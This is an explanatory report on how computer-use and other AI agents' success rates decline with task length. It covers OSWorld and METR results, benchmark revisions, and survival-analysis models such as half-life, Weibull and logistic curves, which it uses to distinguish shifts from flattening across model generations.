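# Do newer computer-use agents fail less as tasks get longer? How the relation between task length and success has changed, 2024–2026

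## The question, and why average scores cannot answer it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with code or other tools. A user types an instruction, such as "export this spreadsheet as a CSV file", and the agent clicks and types until it judges the job finished. Anthropic made this ability available to developers in October 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released an agent three months later, and many others have followed.

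Computer-use agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4V and grouped its results by how long people had needed for the same tasks. The agent completed 16.78% of the tasks that took a person less than a minute, 13.12% of those that took one to three minutes, and 4.59% of those that took longer. Plotting success rate against task length gives a length–success curve, which for this agent fell almost to zero. Agents now score several times higher overall, but those scores show very little about whether their success rate also falls less as tasks get longer.

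### What an agent does in one step, and how a task is scored

The agent works in a loop, and each pass is a step. It first receives an observation of the computer, usually a screenshot. Some set-ups add the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The model then produces an action, and the computer carries it out. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that reasons in writing about current and past screenshots before it acts.

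In Xie and colleagues' OSWorld benchmark, agents act by writing short pieces of Python code that, for example, click a given pixel or press Ctrl+C. The code can contain loops, so one step may include many actions. A run ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

A script then scores the attempt by comparing the final state of the machine with what the task required. If the instruction was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data to see whether they are gone. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 of these checking functions. They also included 30 impossible tasks, mostly requests for features that do not exist, which an agent passes by saying they cannot be done. A few checks give partial credit, but the score depends on the end state. An agent that opens the wrong menu and backs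 out scores the same as one that made no mistakes, while one that gets nineteen of twenty necessary actions right usually scores zero. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) add in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that a failing score does not show whether the cause was the model's reading of the screen, its handling of earlier information, or unpredictable behavior by the computer.

### OSWorld and the length of its tasks

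Most histories of progress in computer-use agents start with OSWorld, because more generations of agents have a score on it than on any comparable test. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and use everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the mail client Thunderbird. Of the tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, says on the *OSWorld* website that testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, and most do, which leaves 361.

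One of the two usual measures of a computer-use task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. But OSWorld's times come from computer science students who had only basic software skills and had not seen the tasks or the applications before. Their median time was 111.94 seconds, though some tasks took fifteen minutes or more, and they got 72.36% of the tasks right.

The other measure is the number of actions (clicks, text entries, keyboard commands) in a reference solution. In its review of the benchmark, the research organisation Epoch AI takes these counts from OSWorld-Human, Abhyankar and colleagues' record of how people solve the tasks. Most tasks need fewer than ten actions, and the median is six. One six-action task is to fill the background layer with green in an image already open in GIMP. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and about 5% need more than 50. One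 of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exam papers and enter the detailed results in a spreadsheet.

The number of applications a task involves is distinct from its length, although multi-application tasks tend to need more actions. The students solved 73.27% of multi-application tasks, slightly above their overall average, but only 49.57% of tasks that took longer than three minutes. Switching between programs and working for a long time were different difficulties for people, and there is no reason to assume in advance that they are the same for agents.

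### From 12% to above 85%

The best result in the 2024 paper was 12.24%, from GPT-4 using the accessibility tree. No model using only screenshots scored above 5.80%. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* reported 14.9% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using only screenshots, against 7.8% for the next-best system. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the model reached 22.0% with a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of 15. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported 61.4% for that model and 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, its predecessor from four months earlier.

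These are developers' own figures, and the benchmark changed over the period they cover. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a reissue on 28 July 2025, after a team of about ten had spent some two months on roughly 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or started to block automated visitors, some instructions had several reasonable readings, and some scripts rejected correct answers. The team mostly repaired the scripts and left the tasks alone where it could, but scores from before and after the reissue are still not comparable, and no fixed correction would put them on one scale. When XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's agent on the reissued tasks, it scored 31.3% at best, well below the 38.1% that OpenAI had reported, even though the repaired scripts accept more correct solutions. XLANG Lab also had to write its own scaffold for the agent (the software around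 a model that supplies its tools, prompts and step limit), so the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

Epoch AI found that about a tenth of the instructions had changed again since the July 2025 reissue. It also found that about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so those tasks can become harder or impossible at any time.

The 2026 scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results workbook last updated on 7 August. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% (March), Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% (both August). The highest score, 90.2%, is from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework built around one or more models that can also act by running code. All but Sonnet 4.6, which falls just short, exceed the human baseline of 72.36%. But that baseline dates from 2024 and comes from students who had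 never used some of the programs and who attempted the tasks before they were repaired.

The step limit also rose, from 15 in the early results to 100 in the 2026 results. The official re-runs cover several models at each limit on the reissued tasks, so they can be used to see how much the limit affects scores.

| Model (reissued OSWorld tasks) | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
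| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Most cells report a single run, so differences of two or three points mean little. At a fixed limit of 15 steps, the Claude models improved from 27.1% to 42.9% within 2025. The newest of the four also gained the most from a higher limit, 20 points between 15 and 100 steps, compared with 8.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This might mean the models are getting better at long tasks, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether a run passes step 15 because the task is long or because the agent is struggling with a short one.

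### One average, three different changes

These scores are poorly suited to studying length because OSWorld has so few long tasks. For the same reason, Epoch AI does not expect length to explain much of the difference between models on it. If the mix of lengths has stayed about the same, an agent that solved almost every task of up to 20 actions and failed every longer one would score about 86%, the same as an agent that solved 86% of tasks at every length. Measuring length by human time narrows the possibilities slightly. Tasks that take people over three minutes made up 30.17% of the original set, so with a similar mix, an agent scoring 86% must have solved at least a little more than half of them, but could have solved them all. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously broken, and those alone could account for much of the best agents' remaining failures. XLANG Lab's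 OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has far longer tasks.

The same problem would arise on a benchmark with many long tasks if we had only the average score. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a test that has the same number of tasks at each of five lengths. An older agent averages 42%, and three possible successors all average 58%.

| Task length (human time) | Older agent | Successor A: shift | Successor B: flattening | Successor C: short-task gain |
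|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 90% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 80% | 70% | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 40% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 8 minutes | 20% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| 16 minutes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| **Average** | **42%** | **58%** | **58%** | **58%** |

Successor A succeeds at each task length as often as the older agent did at half that length. This is a *shift*, in which the curve moves towards longer tasks but keeps its shape. From any given success rate, doubling the task length still lowers the rate by as much as it did for the older agent.

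Successor B's success rate falls less with each doubling of task length than the older agent's does, a change called *flattening*. Successor B is no better than the older agent on one-minute tasks, but it completes more than three times as many of the sixteen-minute ones. We might hope to see this change if newer agents had become better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

Successor C completes nearly all the short tasks but is no better than the older agent on the long ones. This *short-task gain* raises the average by the same 16 points, but success now falls more steeply with task length than it did for the older agent.

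The three successors would perform very differently on longer tasks. Given a 32-minute task, Successor A should succeed about 10% of the time, since that was the older agent's rate at 16 minutes. Successor B might succeed a quarter of the time if its gentle decline continues. There is no reason to expect Successor C to do better than the older agent would have. Real agents may combine these changes, and telling the changes apart in real data requires a more exact definition of a curve's shape than "steep" or "gentle".

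### Why length is an imperfect measure

Even with results for every task length, a falling curve would not prove that length causes the failures, because longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. The students' own results suggest this. They solved 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute and 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, but barely half of the rest. Such a sudden drop looks more like a change in the kind of task than a gradual build-up of slips. Epoch AI suspects that many of the long times reflect people learning to use an unfamiliar program such as GIMP. If so, human time on those tasks partly measures how obscure the software is.

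Counting reference actions avoids that problem but introduces others. Spreadsheet tasks need more actions than most, and the GPT-4V agent of 2024 was especially weak on them, often scoring zero on LibreOffice Calc tasks. Some of the apparent decline with length in those early results may therefore be due to the agent's weakness on spreadsheets.

Reference actions are also a good measure of task length only if the agent works as a person would. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and that on another 30% a script could replace much of the intended clicking. One task, filling every blank cell in a block of 120 with the value above it, is tedious by hand but easy in Python. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for handling spreadsheets in a set-up without a code tool, but did not count how often models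 do this. An agent that learns to use scripts this way can complete a task with many reference actions in only a few steps. Its success rate would then fall less as the number of reference actions rises, even if it had become no more reliable at each step.

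## What shifting and flattening mean mathematically

The simplest model of a length–success curve treats a task as a series of steps, all of which the agent must get right. Let e be the per-step error rate, the chance that a given step introduces a mistake that would fail the task if left uncorrected. Suppose for now that the agent never corrects a mistake, that e is the same at every step, and that an error at one step has no bearing on the next. The agent then gets through one step with probability 1 − e, through two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and through a task of n steps with probability

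success = (1 − e)^n

Even a small chance of error at each step makes failure likely on a long enough task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a less than even chance of finishing a 69-step task. With a 2% error rate, the same is true of a 35-step task.

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time until failure, this agent has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, is e at every step. Real agents may not behave like this, and Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline. In its general form, the probability of success is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where hₖ is the hazard at step k. The hazard may vary partly because errors can cluster. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a system that edits code. When it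 ran on GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may come from harder files.

### Why a lower error rate is a shift

Suppose a new agent makes errors half as often as its predecessor, 1% of the time instead of 2%.

| Steps in the task | 2% error per step | 1% error per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60.3% | 77.8% | 17 points |
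| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24 points |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23 points |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 12 points |
| 400 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 2 points |

The new agent succeeds on 61% of 50-step tasks, up from 36% for the old agent. On a graph with a linear length axis, the new agent's curve looks flatter because it drops by 39 percentage points over the first 50 steps, while the old agent's drops by 64.

But the new agent's success rate at 100 steps is almost exactly the old agent's at 50, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.98^50. Throughout the table, each figure for the new agent is close to the old agent's figure one row up. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of length has the same width, the new curve is therefore a pure shift of the old one, one doubling to the right.

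The linear graph correctly shows that ten extra steps lower the old agent's success rate by 18% of its previous value and the new agent's by 10%, which matters to someone deciding whether to add ten steps to a job. But a linear axis makes almost any improvement look like flattening, because stretching a curve sideways always makes it less steep. It can't show whether the new agent handles a doubling of task length any better.

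An agent can also produce this shift without becoming more accurate at each step. If it still makes errors on 2% of steps but needs half as many steps for the same work, its success rate plotted against human time is about the same as if it had halved its error rate. This holds if the agent saves the same share of steps on short and long tasks. If it saves a larger share on long tasks by using scripts, the curve flattens.

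### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so Ord expressed the hazard per minute of human time instead of per step. If t is the task's length in human time and h the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

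success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and also the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate.

Ord argued that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as an hour's work carries the same total risk of failure whether we treat it as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones. This also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

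Ord drew exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard, over METR's results and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, even though his have one adjustable parameter and METR's have two. His model also implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing mistakes, or that the pattern may come from combining results from people of different ability.

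Ord made no formal statistical comparison at the time. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he changed his mind and accepted that a constant hazard was probably wrong, because a more flexible curve fitted to METR's data showed a falling hazard for every model.

### Curves that can change shape

A constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it can shift but never flatten. The curve that persuaded Ord was the Weibull, which has two:

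success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale parameter λ is the length at which success has fallen to about 37%, and the shape parameter k sets how steeply the curve falls around it. When k = 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls with length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the length changes a success rate of S to S^(2^k). If an agent succeeds half the time at some length, its success rate at twice that length is 25% if k = 1, 38% if k = 0.5, and 6% if k = 2.

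METR uses a logistic curve instead. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it,

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, so they are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The slope β is how much they fall with each doubling of task length. With β = 0.69, each doubling halves the odds, so two doublings take success from 50% to 33% to 20%. With β = 1.39, each doubling cuts the odds to a quarter, and success goes from 50% to 20% to 6%. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length t at which log₂(t) = α/β. Some work, such as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), states the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of length. Multiplying that slope by 0.69 gives the slope per doubling.

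The logistic curve also fits a different account of failure, in which errors need not build up. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay replying to Ord, likens a task's duration to a player's strength in a rating system such as chess's Elo, where the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two players' strengths. A four-hour task is then a stronger opponent than a one-hour task, and need not be equivalent to four one-hour tasks in a row.

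In either family, a shift raises λ or the 50% horizon and leaves k or β unchanged. Flattening lowers k or β, and a short-task gain raises it. For the invented older agent and its three successors, the table below lists the task length at which each agent reaches a given success rate, interpolated where necessary, and the slope and horizon of a straight line fitted to each agent's log-odds.

| | Older agent | Successor A: shift | Successor B: flattening | Successor C: short-task gain |
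|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 80% success | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min | 3.2 min |
| Length at 60% success | 2 min | 4 min | 4 min | 4.3 min |
| Length at 40% success | 4 min | 8 min | 11 min | 5.7 min |
| Slope β | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% time horizon | 2.8 min | 5.6 min | 6.6 min | 5.8 min |

The three successors have identical averages and similar 50% horizons, so neither the averages nor a chart of time horizons would distinguish them. Their slopes differ, and so do the task lengths in the upper rows of the table. Successor A doubles the older agent's length at every success rate, while Successor B gains most at low success rates and Successor C at high ones.

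If k or β falls while the 50% horizon stays the same, the agent does better on tasks longer than the horizon but worse on shorter ones, as Ord points out for k. A lower k or β is therefore not an improvement in itself. Successor B avoids the loss on short tasks only because its horizon also rises. These curves cannot fully describe Successor C. It matches the older agent exactly at eight and sixteen minutes, which no single steeper line can reproduce, so its β of 1.8 is only a rough summary.

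The way analysts fit the curve can also determine the answer in advance. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline is a version of METR's model that gives every AI the same β. That may be a sensible way to estimate horizons from noisy data, but it assumes that all progress is a shift, so it can't provide evidence for that claim.

If an agent's hazard is constant, cutting it by some factor multiplies every time horizon by that factor. The web version of Ord's half-life essay says this holds whatever the curve's shape, but it is not true in general. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.5, halving the hazard everywhere makes all the horizons four times as long. This is still a shift, but its size depends on k, so a doubling of horizons does not always mean that the agent's hazard has halved.

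### Recovery

Ord's inference that agents recover poorly does not follow from an exponential curve. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and each repair puts the run back where it would have been. A step now loses the run only if it introduces an error, with probability e, and the agent fails to repair that error, with probability 1 − r. The effective loss per step is e(1 − r), so

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

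With e = 2% and r = 0.5, the agent loses 1% of its remaining runs at each step. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps and never repairs them has the same curve, as does one that makes mistakes on 10% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten. Final results alone can't distinguish fewer errors from a constant rate of recovery, however many tasks we test.

In practice a repair takes time, and the error may ruin the run first. Wang and colleagues model this by treating each run as clean, contaminated by an error, or unrecoverable. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable. If the agent never repairs anything, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% are clean.

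These figures are illustrative, but they let us check the simpler formula. At each step, repair is five times as likely as permanent failure, so the agent repairs five out of six errors in time, and the formula gives a loss of 3% × 1/6 = 0.5% per step. In the full model, the loss settles at 0.46% after about ten steps. It is higher at the start because a short task may end before the agent has repaired its latest error. Delayed repair therefore bends the curve slightly for very short tasks, but for longer ones a constant recovery rate again gives a constant hazard.

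Recovery flattens the rest of the curve only if the agent repairs a larger share of its errors on longer tasks. For example, an agent with a 2% error rate per step might repair none of its errors on 25-step tasks, half on 50-step tasks and three quarters on 100-step tasks. Its rate of unrepaired errors per step then halves each time the length doubles, and it succeeds about 60% of the time at all three lengths. If the share of errors it leaves unrepaired shrinks by only a quarter with each doubling, success falls from 60% to 47% to 32%. This decline corresponds to a Weibull curve with k ≈ 0.58 and is still much slower than that of an agent that never recovers, whose success falls from 60% to 36% to 13%.

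An agent might well repair a larger share of its errors on long tasks, because there is more time for mistakes to show up and for the agent to correct them. But if a newer agent increases the share it repairs by the same proportion at every task length, the curve only shifts. Better error correction is therefore not evidence of flattening unless we know which task lengths it helps most.

Even when every step is recorded, the scoring method can make it impossible to measure r directly. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave small, freely available models chains of up to eight tool calls and compared each call with a fixed correct path. Each tool turned one number into another by a formula that the model couldn't see, so after one wrong call the model held the wrong number and couldn't work out the right one. None of the 580 wrong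 steps that were followed by another step led back to the correct path, and chance alone would have produced about 0.006 returns. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would also have shown no returns.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved answers, counting each call as correct if it was right for the number the model actually had. An earlier error had appeared to eliminate all later accuracy under the original scoring, but with the new scoring it reduced later accuracy by about 15% for one model and 32% for another, with wide margins of error.

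### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

So far we have assumed that every task of a given length has the same error rate. Now suppose half the tasks at each length are easy, with a 0.5% chance of error per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The agent never recovers from an error, and its hazard is constant within each task.

| Steps in the task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent error per step |
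|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 77% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.6% | 31% | 1.2% |

The combined results imply an error rate of 2.5% per step on the short tasks and 1.2% on the long ones. A Weibull curve through the two combined success rates has k = 0.67, although k is 1 in both groups. The combined error rate falls because the hard tasks drop out of the successes, not because the agent becomes more careful as it goes on. The agent still completes many of the hard tasks at 10 steps but fails almost all of them at 100, where 99% of its successes come from the easy group.

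Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao shows that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with β of 0.69 or less per doubling, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Even tasks with a rising hazard can produce such a curve if their difficulty varies enough. A fitted k below 1 therefore correctly describes the combined curve, but it doesn't show that an agent's risk falls as it works.

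Mixed difficulty also affects comparisons between generations. If a new agent halves its error rate on easy and hard tasks alike, the combined curve only shifts. If it improves only on the easy tasks, from 0.5% to 0.05% errors per step, overall success rises from 77% to 80% at 10 steps and from 31% to 48% at 100 steps, and k falls from 0.67 to 0.51. This counts as flattening by the definition used here, even though the agent is no better at recovering from errors or staying on track.

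If longer tasks are also harder per step, as they may be on OSWorld, the bias is in the opposite direction. In the extreme case where all 10-step tasks are easy and all 100-step tasks are hard, success falls from 95% to 0.6%, and the hazard appears to rise tenfold.

Running the same tasks more than once can help show whether the hazard falls during a task or the tasks just differ in difficulty. In the mixed example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 63% of the 10-step tasks and in a single run on 63% of the 20-step tasks. The two figures match because each task has a constant hazard, so two 10-step runs carry the same risk as one 20-step run. If instead all tasks were equally difficult and the hazard fell with k = 0.67, the agent would succeed twice in a row on 60% of the 10-step tasks but in a single run on 67% of the 20-step tasks, because it would have to get through the risky opening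 steps again in the second 10-step run.

Zhao uses this comparison to estimate k within tasks. The method requires independent runs and the same mix of difficulty at every length. It also assumes that a long task is like a short one carried on for longer, which METR's data can't confirm because they include no task at two lengths. Zhao applied the method to METR's runs and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the hazard falls within tasks.

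### Choosing a scale for success

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much an agent has improved at different task lengths, because success can't go below 0% or above 100%. A pure shift that cut the error rate per step from 2% to 1% raised success by 17 points at 25 steps and 24 points at 50, which looks like flattening. The same shift raised success by 23 points at 100 steps but only 2 points at 400, which looks like improvement mainly on short tasks.

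The natural scale for errors that build up is ln(−ln(success rate)), on which higher values mean lower success. A Weibull curve plotted this way against ln(t) is a straight line with slope k, so a shift moves the line sideways and flattening makes it less steep. In the example, halving the error rate lowers the value by 0.70 at every length. On the log-odds scale, the same change raises the value by 0.83 at 25 steps and 2.16 at 200, so the new agent's curve would wrongly seem flatter.

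For logistic curves, a pure shift leaves the slope unchanged in log-odds. Log-odds are also better for comparisons with METR's published slopes. The invented older agent and Successor A both have a log-odds slope of 0.9 per doubling. On the ln(−ln success) scale, their slopes over the same five lengths are 0.58 and 0.69, so a pure shift would look like a steeper curve.

When the two agents' success rates overlap, we don't need to choose a scale. We can find the lengths at which each agent reaches 80%, 60% and 40% success, as in the table of successors, and compare them. If the ratio between the two agents' lengths is the same at every success rate, the change is a shift on any scale.

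When two agents' success rates don't overlap, which one declines more with task length can depend on the scale. In 2024, the GPT-4V agent and a group of students both attempted OSWorld's tasks. Between tasks of under a minute and tasks of over three minutes, the students' success rate fell by 35 percentage points and the agent's by 12. In log-odds the declines were similar, at 1.7 for the students and 1.4 for the agent. On the ln(−ln success) scale the students' decline was again much larger, at 1.46 against 0.55. These results don't settle whether the agent or the students coped better with length. A claim that a newer agent has flattened should hold on both the log-odds and ln(−ln success) scales before we give it much weight.

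Straight lines on either scale can mislead if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's tasks get hardly any more difficult for AIs as human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, and then get harder again. An agent whose results fall mostly within that range will seem to have a gentler slope than a successor tested mainly on longer tasks, even if length affects both agents in the same way.

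Both scales also magnify small differences near 0% and 100%, and neither can represent a score of exactly 0% or 100%. On a set of 50 tasks, going from 48 successes to 49 raises the log-odds by 0.71, while going from 24 to 25 raises them by 0.08. Faulty tasks also distort high scores. If a tenth of the short tasks are impossible to pass, an agent that completes 99% of the others scores 89%, and its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.1. This hides most of its lead on short tasks and makes its curve look flatter than it is.

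## Fitted curves across model generations

Testing whether the curve's shape has changed requires results from several generations of models on the same tasks, with a score and a human completion time for each task. METR publishes such results for its own test suite, and the only direct estimates of curve shape across generations appear to come from them. The suite contains software and research tasks, so the findings may not carry over to computer-use agents.

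METR's current suite has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To measure how long most tasks take people, METR paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. Each model attempts each task several times.

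### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, asked whether larger AI models become more robust on long tasks, rather than only making fewer errors overall. The paradox is that a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways to suppress errors, and larger models might have something similar. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve and a logistic curve to each model's results on the METR tasks, and to the results of the people who had attempted them.

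The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest recent models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models did not have a lower k than weaker ones. Almost all the improvement was in the scale parameter λ, which differed by orders of magnitude between the oldest and newest models. (Here λ is defined as a length, so it rises as models improve. Hamilton describes it as a hazard rate, which falls.) When Hamilton repeated the analysis on new data in early February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same λ as people, but their k was still higher.

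The table shows what these values of k mean for agents with the same 50% time horizon.

| Shape | Success at ⅛ of the horizon | At the horizon | At 2 × the horizon | At 8 × the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.37 (people) | 73% | 50% | 41% | 22% |
| k = 0.6 | 82% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| k = 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 27% | 1% |

On this evidence, newer models can do longer tasks, but each doubling of task length beyond their horizon lowers their success rate about as much as it did for earlier models.

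Ord read the results this way in his February response. He saw the models' values of k as clustered around 0.6, with little change over the years, and attributed the growth in time horizons to λ. He dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve's better fit was not his reason, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, as we would expect from an agent with a flatter curve. Before seeing the fit, Ord was therefore quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value. Instead, its k was similar to that of other models, and its λ was similar to that of people. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the results for any one model may be too noisy.

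That noise limits what we can infer about a trend from the fits. Hamilton warns that he estimated two correlated parameters from limited data, so an error in one can partly offset an error in the other. The problem is worst for early models that failed almost everything beyond the shortest tasks. The range from 0.6 to 0.9 is also wide. At eight times the horizon, a value of 0.6 implies a 9% success rate and 0.9 implies 1%, so the scatter could hide a flattening that mattered in practice.

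Long tasks would help most to determine the curve's shape, but the suite has few of them. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five. It is also unclear from the data which family of curves is right, since the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two agree closely at middling success rates but, according to Ord, the Weibull curve implies a 99% time horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

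k might also stay the same however the agents change, because success at a given length depends heavily on which task the agent gets. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, never succeeds at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the slope of the curve comes mostly from this spread in difficulty, the slope will be similar for every model that attempts the suite, and better error correction on long tasks may barely change it.

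The same spread could also explain why k was below 1, which Hamilton took as a hopeful sign that models become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao's comparison of repeated runs suggested that the hazard rises with length for the five strongest models in the older data, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

### The slopes of the newest models

Logistic fits are a second way to look for a change in shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares how well several kinds of curve predict new results. For each model, METR left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, ahead of curves with a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models, and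 the shared slope did better on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy.

This weakly favours a shift. A shared slope could predict best because the models' slopes are equal, or because there are too few tasks to estimate each slope well. METR concludes only that separate slopes add too much noise to be worth having.

The slopes for individual models give some reason to suspect a recent change. Zhao fitted them for the strongest models on the current suite and, in some cases, on the earlier suite of 170 tasks. The table lists the models in order of release and gives their slopes as β per doubling of task length.

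| Model | 50% time horizon (228 tasks) | β (170 tasks) | β (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | – | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.7 hours | – | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | – | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | – | 0.46 |
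| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | – | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | – | 0.48 |

On the current suite, the first seven models have slopes between 0.55 and 0.70, while the last three have slopes between 0.42 and 0.48. Taken at face value, the curves have flattened. On tasks eight times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed 14% of the time with a slope of 0.60 and 22% of the time with a slope of 0.42.

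But the slopes are not precise enough to take at face value. Zhao gives no margins of error, and GPT-5's slope is 0.77 on the old suite and 0.55 on the new one. That gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the new suite.

Rare failures on very easy tasks can also make a strong model's curve look too flat. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon, so even a few failures there lower the fitted slope. METR showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The new horizons imply a slope of roughly 0.65, typical of the earlier models.

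Few data points constrain the slope at the long-task end of the curve. A model with a 12-hour horizon has attempted hardly any tasks that are much too long for it, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on the fit. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning optimisation tasks on which it had done very well.

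Errors in the human times flatten the curve further, because they mix easier tasks with harder ones at each recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.53. The correction is very uncertain. It also raises older models' 80% horizons, so it may not close the gap between the generations.

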